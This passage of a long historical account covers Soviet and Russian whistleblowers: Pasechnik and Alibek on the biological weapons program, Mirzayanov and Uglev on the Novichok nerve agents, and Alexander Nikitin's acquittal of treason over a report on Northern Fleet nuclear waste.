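By 1988 Pasechnik was planning to defect, but he had never been allowed to travel abroad. According to *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001), he got his chance in 1989, when he volunteered to complete a purchase from a French maker of laboratory equipment and went to Toulouse to sign the contracts. In October he evaded his KGB minder and contacted the British embassy in Paris. Saxon wrote that he telephoned, while Zilinskas and The Times reported that he went in person. British intelligence confirmed his identity within hours and flew him to England.

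Pasechnik's credibility was easier to establish than the details of his account. Western agencies knew little about him, and officials at first treated his information with caution, as The Irish Times noted in *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. Davis and colleagues from several fields questioned him for months and could compare his answers with existing intelligence. Kelly considered this comparison invaluable in judging Pasechnik's credibility. It could show that he knew real places and people, but it couldn't confirm what happened inside the buildings.

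Davis remembered his heart sinking when he read the first message about Pasechnik. Analysts had argued over whether any Soviet program was tactical, for use against troops, or strategic, able to decide a war by striking an enemy's homeland. Pasechnik described a program with a large strategic element, including diseases that spread from person to person, such as plague and smallpox.

Pasechnik also said that his institute had worked intensively since 1985 on a strain of plague that antibiotics would not cure, but he told Urban that the work on resistance had not succeeded by the time he left. He also doubted that plague would be much use on a battlefield, because the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill. That he volunteered both points suggests he was not trying to frighten his hosts. Press accounts later exaggerated the plague work. The Irish Times reported that by 1987 the Soviet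 Union could make "super plagues" every week in quantities large enough to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

Pasechnik was near the top of Biopreparat and had heard its council discuss sabotage as well as open war, but he had no access to the Defense Ministry's institutes or to most information about stockpiles, targets and war plans. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the ministry had yet spoken truthfully about its part of the program. Pasechnik also said he had learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. That is believable, because the program told its staff so little, but it was also a convenient claim for the former head of one of its institutes.

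### What Moscow told itself

Soviet officials quickly realized how much Pasechnik could reveal. Internal papers that Hoffman published show them arguing that winter over how much to admit. In December 1989 they decided to keep the tainted-meat story, although the memorandum recording the decision included a hint that the military site might have been involved. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed being slightly more open by telling Western governments that Moscow was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident and offering the Americans some exchange of information.

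Five days later the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the site, and that an exchange would contradict Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Communist Party officials complained that he had had no right to disclose the subject to the 15 people who received his draft.

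The British and American governments chose to raise the matter privately. On 14 May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day, at President Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent him an account of the program. Hoffman calls the memo a "very selective" history. On 17 May the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, while they were in a car together. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check.

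At the end of July, a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's reply. Shevardnadze duly told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here" and added that lying was always unproductive.

It is less clear how much Gorbachev knew before May 1990. Hoffman leaves the question open, but Zilinskas reported that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 that gradually scaled the program back, and it is hard to see how he could have done so without knowing it existed.

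### The January 1991 visits

Under this pressure, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat. The two sides spent months negotiating over the sites, the length of the visits and the size of the team, and the Soviet institutes used the time to clean up and rehearse their cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors saw four institutes in two weeks. They had chosen places Pasechnik knew well so they could compare what they saw with what he had told them.

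Their Soviet hosts spent much of the available time on speeches. They allowed no video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. At Obolensk they kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. Elsewhere on the site, Davis entered a steel chamber and found the light did not work. When a colleague handed him a small flashlight, a Soviet official seized his hand and would not let go for several minutes. Davis saw that the inside of the door was badly dented, as one would expect if people had set off explosives in the chamber to spread germs. His hosts told him the door had fitted poorly and workmen had used a hammer on it.

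At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The Soviet Union's legitimate store of the virus was in Moscow. Davis's group waited for about an hour while their hosts made telephone calls, apparently to find out what to say. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, staff said that the test chambers were agricultural equipment and that the milling machines were for grinding salt.

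Kelly concluded that this visit and the later ones confirmed that Pasechnik had been accurate about the sites the teams saw, and gave them confidence in what he had said about others. The teams found no "smoking gun", since every building and machine could have had some peaceful use. The case depended on how well Pasechnik's account fitted the equipment and on how poor the excuses were. Even so, the visits provided a kind of corroboration that *The Sunday Times* could never have obtained at Dimona.

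Moscow insisted on visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites and saw rusting equipment and derelict production lines from before 1969. Its members claimed the Americans had merely mothballed their program. Davis thought some of them privately believed otherwise.

### Alibek's arrival and Yeltsin's admission

Kanatjan Alibekov, who had taken part on the Soviet side, was first deputy director of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992, according to Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*. He moved to the United States in 1992, became known as Ken Alibek, and confirmed to the Americans that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors. Pasechnik had known one institute thoroughly, while Alibek had helped manage the whole organization, and Kelly judged that Alibek had the better overview.

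By then the Russian government had begun to admit the truth. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak, and he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about its cause. In February 1992 he privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct. In April he banned the program and promised larger pensions to the victims' families, who apparently never received the increase. He went public in a newspaper interview on 27 May and recalled telling Bush, "We are still deceiving you". Yeltsin told a journalist that he had kept quiet about Sverdlovsk for so long because nobody had asked him about it.

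Yeltsin, as head of state, fully and officially acknowledged the biological weapons program before Alibek defected that autumn. Pasechnik's evidence contributed to the admission, as did the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yeltsin's own grievance. Kelly credited the Western inquiry with encouraging the admission, not forcing it.

### Why the trilateral process stalled

It remained unclear whether the work had stopped after Yeltsin's order. In August 1992 the British and American governments, acting on information from another defector, wrote to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the program were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban obtained the letter and asked a Russian deputy foreign minister about it. The deputy minister conceded that his ministry did not know what Biopreparat was doing: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

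On 14 September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three governments were to work out rules for visiting military ones. That November, a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's former institute. The British and American observers asked all the questions, and the commission found nothing wrong.

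The teams then visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. They had been to only one of these, Obolensk, before. At the other three, they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But the Russians defined each "site" by its legal ownership, so neighboring buildings were off limits even on the same grounds.

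On the return visits, Russian inspectors went to two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The American pharmaceutical industry was furious. Kelly believed that its reaction contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has none.

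By 1994 the talks were bogged down in procedure. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their past programs, but the one Russia eventually gave fell well short of what they expected. No Western team ever entered the Defense Ministry's biological institutes under the process. The process ended after the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart in April 1996 and received no answer.

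Russian obstruction was the main cause of the failure, but Western governments also let the matter drop. They had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed, and Davis recalled that they did not want to destabilize Yeltsin. Russia later retracted much of what Yeltsin had admitted. In 1998 a Defense Ministry general again denied that Compound 19 had caused the outbreak. Leitenberg and Zilinskas reported in 2012 that Russia officially maintained that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive program.

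### Which of Alibek's claims held up?

Alibek told the public far more than Pasechnik did, and specialists have argued about him ever since. Other evidence supports much of his account. When an American team visited the Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, in 1995, it found a factory able to produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen other former Soviet scientists, and their history supports him on the size of the program, its systematic deception and its use of genetic engineering. They also confirmed that Soviet scientists had spent years trying to create a "chimera", a virus with genes from two or more organisms, but this does not show that the scientists ever turned one into a weapon. Davis, who took the idea seriously, said it was "right at the edge" of what was possible.

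Alibek and the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas disagree most clearly about missiles. Alibek described Soviet preparations in 1988 to arm SS-18 intercontinental missiles with biological agents. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviets never completed or tested such a system. Alibek may have been describing a real plan, but many readers came away thinking that germ-carrying missiles had stood ready to hit American cities.

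Alibek's figures for the stockpile are also uncertain. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, he wrote of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. But by his own account, the Defense Ministry, not Biopreparat, stored the weapons, and no outside inspector has seen those stores. His claim that Russia was still developing biological weapons under the guise of defensive research is uncertain too. He made it to RFE/RL (1998) six years after leaving the country, and Russian officials denied it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept parts of the program, but that the truth might also be less alarming.

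So Alibek seems most reliable on the organization he helped run and least reliable on the military's work. His critics also face this limit. Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, noted that most of their witnesses were laboratory scientists and managers, and that they could describe only two weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer. Carus found it hard to believe that such a vast program had produced so little. The critics' case that no missile was finished is persuasive, but they had no more access to the Defense Ministry's files than Alibek's supporters did.

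### Going public

Pasechnik remained anonymous for a little over three years, until Urban named and interviewed him in *The Spectator*, a British magazine, on 23 January 1993. The article accompanied a BBC television report, and Urban wrote that the British press had never printed the name before. Saxon likewise dated the British government's permission for Pasechnik to speak to early 1993. Zilinskas wrongly gave the year he was named as 1994, citing work by the journalist James Adams, who profiled Pasechnik in a book that year.

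Pasechnik worked for ten years at a British government microbiology research center in Wiltshire, then founded a company to develop new drugs, starting with a treatment for tuberculosis. His wife and children were eventually able to join him. After the anthrax letter attacks in the United States in 2001, he offered the British government his research on the disease. He died of a stroke that November, aged 64. Alibek settled in the United States, where he wrote his memoir and became a prominent commentator on the threat of biological weapons.

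Both men were beyond the reach of Russian courts, unlike their former colleagues who stayed behind. Anyone in Russia who reveals details of secret programs from before 1992 can still go to prison.

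## How did Vil Mirzayanov expose the Novichok program?

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons research, revealed a new class of nerve agent called Novichok ("newcomer"). Pasechnik and Alibek had left the country before they talked, but Mirzayanov stayed in Moscow and went to the newspapers, and the Russian state put him on trial. Most people outside Russia first heard of Novichok in 2018, after a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury.

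### A chemist who looked for leaks

Mirzayanov, an ethnic Tatar born in 1935, joined the State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology in 1965, according to the Iofe Center's archive biography, *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*. His wife told the Los Angeles Times, in *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero*, that even saying one worked at the institute counted as revealing a state secret.

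Mirzayanov specialized in detecting minute traces of toxic agents in air, water and soil. For his last five years at the institute, he ran the department for countering foreign technical intelligence, which monitored the institute's fumes and waste water for anything that could reveal what it was making. He helped start production of new agents and took part in field trials, but he did not design the agents. He described all this to the Russian magazine *Novoye Vremya* just before his arrest. An English version appeared in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report* (1992), a US government collection of translated press articles.

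In the same interview, Mirzayanov recalled that the scientists had often asked the military how and against whom chemical weapons would be used, but had never got an intelligible answer. Most carried on out of inertia. The pay was slightly above average, and their skills were of little use elsewhere.

Mirzayanov objected when the secret work continued after Moscow had promised to stop. Gorbachev announced an end to chemical weapons production in 1987 and signed an agreement with President Bush in 1990 to stop it. In the spring of 1991, according to Mirzayanov, Gorbachev awarded the Lenin Prize, one of the highest Soviet honors, to the generals and managers behind the new agent. Diplomats in Geneva were drafting a worldwide ban, but their lists of chemicals to control did not include the agent. Mirzayanov concluded that the military meant to use American money to give up its old stocks while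 keeping the new weapon. He later told the American author David Wise that it had occurred to him that he was "engaged in a criminal enterprise".

One of the prizewinners was General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy chief of the Soviet chemical troops. By 1992 he was Yeltsin's chief adviser on chemical disarmament.

### From a Moscow tabloid to the *Baltimore Sun*

Mirzayanov first went public on 10 October 1991 in *Kuranty*, a Moscow newspaper. Neither Western governments nor the security service reacted, but his wife said his superiors noticed. When the institute cut its staff early in 1992, he was one of the first to lose his job.

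He then found an ally in Lev Fedorov, a chemist at the Academy of Sciences who had never had access to secret work and who campaigned about the pollution left by weapons plants. Together they wrote "Poisoned Politics" for the weekly *Moscow News* of 20 September 1992. They reported that the institute had created a nerve agent more powerful than any in the American arsenal, that a factory had produced a trial batch, and that field tests had continued in Uzbekistan in early 1992. If so, the tests continued around the time Yeltsin promised, in January, to observe the agreement with the Americans.

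The day before the article came out, the two men visited Will Englund, the Moscow correspondent of the *Baltimore Sun*. Englund recalled in the *NZ Herald* that they hoped coverage in the West would give them some protection, since Russia depended on American aid. The Western experts he consulted were highly skeptical, but he wrote a story that day and spent the next month looking for other scientists from the institute. One was Andrei Zheleznyakov, who had been poisoned by a tiny amount of Novichok in a laboratory accident in 1987. He never recovered, and he died in July 1993. Englund's longer article, reprinted in Lowry's *Novichuk* (2018), ran on 18 October 1992 and revealed the program's code name, Foliant.

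Mirzayanov and Fedorov offered testimony with details that other people could check, such as the institute's name, the test site and the prize, but they gave no chemical formulas. Mirzayanov had no photographs, unlike Vanunu, and he did not undergo months of questioning by an intelligence service, as Pasechnik did with the British. The first corroboration came from Englund's other witnesses. Zheleznyakov's evidence was especially useful because he had handled the agent himself and been injured by it, though he could not establish how much of the agent existed.

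### The arrest and what it implied

Officials signed the order for Mirzayanov's arrest two days after Englund's second article. On the morning of 22 October, officers of the Security Ministry, the successor to the KGB, came to his apartment. Mirzayanov kept them outside for about an hour while he telephoned friends. The officers also detained Fedorov but soon let him go. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*, they could treat Fedorov only as a witness because he had never signed a secrecy pledge.

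The ministry then tried to stop the story from spreading. Officers confiscated another article by the two chemists from the weekly *Argumenty i Fakty*, but a different newspaper printed it within days. *Novoye Vremya* also published its interview with them, ignoring official advice to wait.

Russian journalists wondered why the authorities had tolerated the 1991 article and then reacted so strongly a year later. The timing suggests the *Baltimore Sun* triggered the reaction. But the institute was also pressing for action. In 1992 its deputy director wrote to ask the Security Ministry to decide on criminal charges, according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*.

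The arrest put the government in an awkward position, because charging Mirzayanov with betraying a state secret implied that the secret was real. Within a week, the newspaper *Trud* asked whether the charge meant that he had told the truth. Officials mostly responded by arguing that Russia had broken no agreement. Kuntsevich told the army newspaper that Russia was keeping its promise not to produce chemical weapons, and that no agreement in force banned research and testing. One of his subordinates made the same argument at a press conference. They were right about the law, but their defense implied that the program existed. Neither Russia nor the United States had ratified the 1990 agreement, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet opened for signature.

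Joshua Lederberg, the president of the New York Academy of Sciences, later urged Moscow to drop the case. In a letter quoted in Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, he wrote that the world would otherwise have to conclude that Mirzayanov was right about the weapons. The prosecution alone did not prove this, because prosecutors could in theory have charged him over one true detail in a largely false story. The newspaper *Izvestia* heard unofficially that his offense was naming the site of the secret work, according to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. But a letter in the case file makes that explanation hard to defend. In April 1993 the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, complained to the investigators that Mirzayanov had disclosed "the results of our chemical weapons research and development", according to extracts published in *The Secret Folio* (2018) by the Russian investigative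 outlet Proekt.

### Secret rules, applied backward

In 1992 Russia had no law of its own defining state secrets. Yeltsin had kept the Soviet standards in force by decree, and the list of protected subjects was secret. At first, Mirzayanov's lawyer, Alexander Asnis, could not see the evidence or meet his client because he lacked security clearance. The ministry filed charges on 30 October. On 3 November a Moscow court released Mirzayanov on his written promise not to leave town.

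The rules changed during the investigation. On 30 March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an order, marked "Top Secret", that added information about chemical weapons to the list of state secrets. Prosecutors then applied it to articles published the year before. Mirzayanov came across the order while preparing his defense, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'*. *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (Moynihan, 1994) placed an article by Wise in the US Congressional Record. Wise suspected that chemical weapons had been missing from the list because Moscow did not want to advertise that it had them. In December 1993 Russia adopted a constitution that forbade prosecutions under unpublished laws. By Mirzayanov's account, the prosecutor told the judges that Russia had the same secrets as the Soviet Union.

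Investigators also tried to get evidence from the press. In April 1993 they summoned Englund to Lefortovo, the former KGB prison. Englund recalled that the questions the interrogator typed differed from the ones he had asked, and that the typed answers differed even more from what Englund had said. Englund refused to sign the record. His interpreter, the former political prisoner Andrei Mironov, signed it instead so that they could leave.

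The trial opened behind closed doors on 6 January 1994, a few days before President Bill Clinton was due in Moscow, and adjourned after half an hour because a judge and Mirzayanov's lawyer were ill. When it resumed on 24 January, the three judges rejected all his motions. Mirzayanov called the proceedings a crime and refused to take further part, so the authorities jailed him again. In *Whistle-blower emerges from jail in Moscow*, Higgins (1994) described a filthy holding cell so small that the prisoners slept in shifts. The prison later moved him to a better cell, which had held Soviet officials arrested after the failed coup of 1991.

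By then the case was an international embarrassment. The US State Department had asked several times for observers at the trial, and American diplomats protested shortly before Clinton's visit. Ambassador Thomas Pickering said it seemed strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about an activity "contrary to a treaty obligation". The convention was not yet in force, so he overstated the law, but he made Washington's view clear to Moscow. Germany also applied pressure, and American scientists and human rights groups campaigned for Mirzayanov's release.

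When Mirzayanov left prison on 22 February, the warden gave him 50 rubles for the metro and advised him to try not to come back. The court had returned the case to the prosecutors, and on 11 March the acting prosecutor general closed it, finding that no crime had taken place. Wise gave most of the credit to Western pressure. Englund thought the prosecutors also needed a pretext, which Mironov supplied by declaring that the signed record of the interrogation was inaccurate. Mirzayanov told Higgins that he was lucky to have so much publicity. Talking to an American newspaper helped to free him, though it had probably also led to his arrest.

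Accounts of how long Mirzayanov spent in jail differ widely. Times Higher Education wrote in 1995 that it was two years, and Englund later remembered months of detention before the trial. Reports from the time are more consistent, giving 11 or 12 days in 1992 and about four weeks in 1994. The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* put the total at about 40 days.

That article also reported that his attempt to win compensation failed. In June 1994 a district court had ordered the prosecutor's office and the institute to pay him 30 million rubles, about $15,500. Human rights activists believed it was the first time a Russian citizen had successfully sued the prosecutors for violating civil or political rights. A month later the city court overturned the award, partly because the law provided no compensation for emotional harm.

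### A second insider and a book of formulas

Vladimir Uglev knew the agents better than Mirzayanov did because he had created some of them. From 1975 to 1990 he worked at a branch of the institute near the closed town of Shikhany, on the Volga. He supported Mirzayanov in *Novoye Vremya* in 1993, relying on his legal immunity as a local councilor, and the Security Ministry opened an investigation into him as well. Waller, who campaigned for the scientists, wrote that Uglev also lost his job over it. That appears to conflict with The Insider's obituary, *Скончался изобретатель «Новичка» Владимир Углев* (2026), which gives 1990 as the end of his work at the branch.

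In later interviews, Uglev confirmed the core of the story and corrected parts of it. Mirzayanov had said in 1992 that the factory made between five and ten tons of the new agent, but Uglev told Proekt it was closer to 200 kilograms. He also said that one version of the weapon, which Mirzayanov had described as a success, never worked, and that the generals had misled the Soviet leadership to win their prize. Uglev was in a better position to know whether the design worked, but no documents support either man's figure for the quantity. Even 200 kilograms would be dangerous, but it suggests a small program that had not yet given the army a usable arsenal.

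The two men also disagreed about the danger of publishing the formulas. In 1993 Uglev warned that anyone who knew how to make the agents could do so easily, and that corrupt officials might sell the secret to other countries or to terrorists. He wanted Russia to declare the agents and put them under strict international control. Waller proposed that governments obtain the formulas and pass them to the treaty's authorities for a classified list. Neither happened, and in 2008 Mirzayanov printed the formulas in a book, according to Komadovsky's *Interview with Vil Mirzayanov*. In the Australian SBS report *Novichok scientist's 'deep regret' over his role in development*, Mirzayanov played down the risk, saying that making the agents takes highly qualified staff and years of research, which only Russia had.

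If Uglev was right, the book created a risk that a confidential report to the treaty's inspectors would have avoided. Mirzayanov could reply that inspectors can't look for a weapon their governments refuse to name, and that 16 years of waiting had produced nothing. Publishing the formulas also made it easier for Moscow to argue that somebody else could have made the poison.

### Salisbury and the Russian denials

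On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Both survived. In June, a local man, Charlie Rowley, found a perfume bottle containing the poison and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died in July.

Britain blamed Moscow. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that Novichok did not exist, and Russia's ambassador to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) denied that his country had ever worked on such a poison. Russia's own records from the 1990s contradict both statements. Besides Kolesnikov's letter, Proekt found documents in the Mirzayanov case file showing that the Soviet leadership had approved Foliant in several directives. Kuntsevich had told Englund in the 1990s that Russia "played the game under the agreed-upon rules" and was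 not stockpiling Novichok, which comes close to admitting that it had some. CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019), a set of slides from a University of Maryland research center, states that Russian officials acknowledged the work to the Americans in private talks in 1994 and called it legitimate. Russia has never acknowledged the work to the OPCW.

Other court files offer weaker evidence. In 1995 a poison on a telephone receiver killed the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi. Prosecutors traced it to Leonid Rink, who had run a laboratory at the Shikhany branch. Mirzayanov used the formula in the file to identify the poison as Novichok. Uglev thought this probable, but an American-based chemist doubted it because the poison seemed to act too slowly. Russian courts also confirmed that the army had exposed soldiers at Shikhany to a nerve agent in 1982. Uglev said it might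 have been Novichok, but nobody has established which agent it was.

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had agreed on its lists of controlled chemicals by the end of 1991, before anyone outside Russia knew much about the Novichok agents. The convention bans any chemical weapon, listed or not, but the lists guide inspectors and the rules for declaring chemicals. In November 2019, 27 years after the *Moscow News* article, members agreed by consensus to add the Novichok agents to the lists. Russia did not object, although it had previously said the agents did not exist.

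The change took effect in June 2020. On 20 August, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia, and the German government soon announced "unequivocal evidence" of Novichok poisoning. That October, The Moscow Times (2020) reported on an investigation by several news outlets, which concluded that Russia had kept developing the agents after officially closing the program. The scientists named in the investigation denied involvement or hung up. The Insider's *We were told we were developing antidotes*, published in May 2026, described tests of Novichok in a St. Petersburg laboratory disguised as a pharmaceutical company.

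### Life after the trial

Mirzayanov stayed in Russia for about two years after the case closed and helped organize a Tatar political party. He emigrated to the United States in 1996 and settled in New Jersey, where he took a post at Rutgers University. He had at first advised Western governments against ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty's American opponents often quoted him. He changed his mind after studying its provisions. In a letter to Senator Richard Lugar, which the Federation of American Scientists circulated, he called himself one of the treaty's "most stalwart advocates" and said it was the best way to get at covert programs.

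Mirzayanov was still living there when Amos, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, visited him in 2018. Uglev stayed in Russia and spent his last years in Anapa, on the Black Sea. After the Salisbury attack, he gave a series of interviews and, according to Meduza's *Vladimir Uglev, one of the developers of the Novichok nerve agent, dies* (2026), helped journalists investigate how the Russian intelligence services had used the poison. He died on 26 October 2026, aged 80.

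Mirzayanov apologized to Navalny on Russian television in September 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Novichok Creator Apologizes to Alexei Navalny* (2020). He told SBS the same month that he could never get over having been part of "this dirty business", and added, "But I just did my job."

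## Why was Alexander Nikitin tried for treason and acquitted?

Russian prosecutors dropped their case against Mirzayanov in 1994, so no court decided whether secret rules could support a conviction. The courts had to decide that question after the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic successor to the KGB, arrested Alexander Nikitin in 1996. Nikitin, a retired naval captain, had helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on nuclear waste in Russia's Northern Fleet.

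Nikitin, born in 1952, served in the fleet until 1985. From 1987 he worked for the Defense Ministry's nuclear safety inspectorate, where he had access to top secret material. According to the court's verdict, available in English in Bellona's *Nikitin case* (2000), he retired in 1992 after signing a promise not to reveal what he had learned. In February 1995 he agreed to write parts of the report for $1,200.

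Bellona worked openly. It had an office in Murmansk, near the fleet's bases, and told senior naval officers about the planned report. According to an account of the trial by Gauslaa (1999), a lawyer on Bellona's side, Bellona's researcher Thomas Nilsen testified that the navy's technical director was among those who supported the idea.

### What the report found

*The Russian Northern Fleet: Sources of Radioactive Contamination*, published in August 1996, counted 270 nuclear reactors in service or storage in the region, about 18 percent of the world's total. Another 108 reactor cores lay in unsafe conditions on land or aboard ships and barges, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Report Warns of Northern Fleet Nuclear Hazards* (1996). Down To Earth's *Disaster dump* (1996) noted that at least 70 idle submarines still had fuel on board.

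Disarmament agreements required Russia to retire 100 submarines within seven years, and the navy had nowhere to put their waste. Its existing stores were full, in very bad condition or both, according to Bellona's *Presentation of the Northern Fleet report* (1996). The report also contained the first public data on Andreyeva Bay, which Bellona later described as the largest store of spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste in Europe.

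*Proliferation and Pollution Risks from Naval Nuclear Activities in Northwest-Russia* (Maerli, 2001) supports the general picture. It also put almost a fifth of the world's reactors in the area and listed 22,700 spent fuel assemblies at Andreyeva Bay. Maerli, a Norwegian researcher outside Bellona, drew partly on Bellona's report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### Who decides what is secret?

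The prosecution objected to only two parts of the report, a section on submarine accidents and a passage about the reactors in Russia's newest submarines. Bellona said it could prove that everything in the report came from open sources.

On 8 August 1995, Nikitin went to the Naval Academy in St. Petersburg, using an officer's identity card he had kept after retiring. Vladimir Artemenkov, a lecturer he knew, showed him classified books about submarine accidents, and Nikitin took notes. Prosecutors said there were four books, but Nikitin said he had looked at two and found only a few useful facts. He had earlier told investigators that some information in the report came from Artemenkov's books, though he could not remember which.

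His better argument was that the facts were already public, regardless of where he had read them. Experts from the General Staff told the court that 60 to 70 percent of the information Nikitin contributed was in open sources but the rest was not. The judges read the published literature themselves and found the disputed reactor details in a naval magazine and in a book about the *Komsomolets*, a submarine that sank in 1989. Other books described two of the accidents in detail. The experts had refused to examine *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a standard British reference work that contained more. But the verdict does not cite a published source for every accident on the charge sheet, so Bellona's claim that everything was public may be true but is unproven.

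The experts said none of this mattered because information stayed secret until the Defense Ministry declassified it, even if newspapers had printed it ten times. Gauslaa pointed out that, by that logic, the name of the *Komsomolets* was still a state secret. One expert complained that the old classification system had worked well, "but now the law has messed things up".

### From the raid to the final ruling

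The FSB raided Bellona's Murmansk office on 5 October 1995. It seized the draft report, interrogated Nikitin, took his passport and questioned more than sixty people. On 6 February 1996 officers arrested him at his home in St. Petersburg and charged him with treason through espionage, which at the time carried ten to fifteen years in prison or the death penalty.

Nikitin wanted the lawyer Yuri Schmidt to defend him, but the FSB insisted that Schmidt first get its security clearance. Mirzayanov's lawyer had faced much the same obstacle. On 27 March 1996 the Constitutional Court ruled that Nikitin could choose his own lawyer, according to Human Rights Watch.

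The authorities also tried to suppress the report. In October 1996 customs officers at St. Petersburg's airport confiscated more than 1,500 copies. The court that later acquitted Nikitin nevertheless ordered 1,553 copies destroyed.

Nikitin spent just over ten months in pretrial detention, from 6 February to 14 December 1996, according to an Amnesty International document. The Los Angeles Times' *Whistle-Blower's Acquittal Upheld* also gives ten months. Amnesty International UK's later *Supreme Court dismisses Prosecutor General's appeal against acquittal of Aleksandr Nikitin* wrongly says he was held for nearly two years. After his release, he could not leave St. Petersburg until his acquittal three years later.

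In January 1997 a deputy prosecutor general ordered the FSB to stop basing the charges on secret rules, but it continued to do so. It brought eight indictments in all, sometimes deleting the references to the secret decrees while still relying on experts who had used them. In May 1998 unknown men followed Nikitin for several days, slashed his tires three times and warned one of his lawyers to stay away from the case. The FSB denied involvement.

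The first trial opened on 20 October 1998 and lasted nine days. The judge, Sergei Golets, ruled that the indictment was too vague to defend against because it did not specify which information was secret, but he sent the case back for more investigation instead of acquitting Nikitin. Prosecutors and defense both appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in February 1999. The European Court of Human Rights' *Nikitin v. Russia* (2003) records that the FSB then gave the new assessment to the same General Staff department that had written the earlier ones. Other experts estimated the damage from the disclosures at $20,000, which represented lost chances to sell Russian reactor technology, not harm to security.

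The eighth indictment followed on 2 July 1999, and Golets opened the second trial on 23 November. Two retired admirals testified for Nikitin. One was his father-in-law. The other, Nikolai Mormul, was unrelated to him but had contributed to the report, and said that every nuclear submarine should have it on its bridge. Artemenkov, the main witness against Nikitin, had died in 1997. He had changed his testimony on the day the FSB reduced the charge against him, which made it less credible. The prosecutor asked for twelve years in prison, the minimum for treason under the new criminal code. On 29 December Golets and two lay judges acquitted Nikitin on all counts.

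The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 17 April 2000. Six weeks later the prosecutor general asked the Presidium, the court's highest panel, to reopen the investigation, arguing that the authorities had violated Nikitin's rights. The Presidium refused on 13 September, holding that prosecutors could not rely on flaws they had had years to correct. Kudrik (2000), who co-wrote the report, wrote that Nikitin was the first person to be fully acquitted after the Russian security police had charged them with high treason.

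### Why secret and retroactive rules could not support a conviction

Russia's 1993 constitution forbids prosecutions under unpublished rules, requires federal law to determine the list of state secrets, and bars laws from creating or increasing criminal liability retroactively. The 1993 secrets law named the kinds of information that officials could classify, but the president had to approve and publish a list before any of it was classified.

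President Yeltsin did not approve a list of state secrets until 30 November 1995, about two months after Nikitin had finished his part of the report. To fill the gap, the General Staff's experts used two secret Defense Ministry decrees, one from August 1996, along with the president's list and later amendments to the law. Nikitin had left the service before the ministry issued either decree, so he could not have read them, and some of the other rules did not exist when he was writing. Prosecutors had used a similar method against Mirzayanov.

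The city court concluded that Russia had no lawful definition of a state secret between 12 December 1993 and 30 November 1995, so Nikitin could not have disclosed one. It added that he had good reason to think the information was open, because the secrets law barred officials from classifying facts about the state of the environment or about accidents that endangered public health.

The prosecutor replied that the decrees were "technical norms", which did not need publishing. But if the decrees imposed no duties on citizens, nobody could be guilty of breaking them. On appeal, prosecutors also argued that Nikitin's promise of secrecy still bound him. The Supreme Court rejected this because no valid list had existed when he wrote the report. According to Bellona's *Supreme Court verdict* (2000), the judges also found that the treason law in force in 1995 covered giving secrets to a foreign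 state, but not to a foreign organization such as Bellona.

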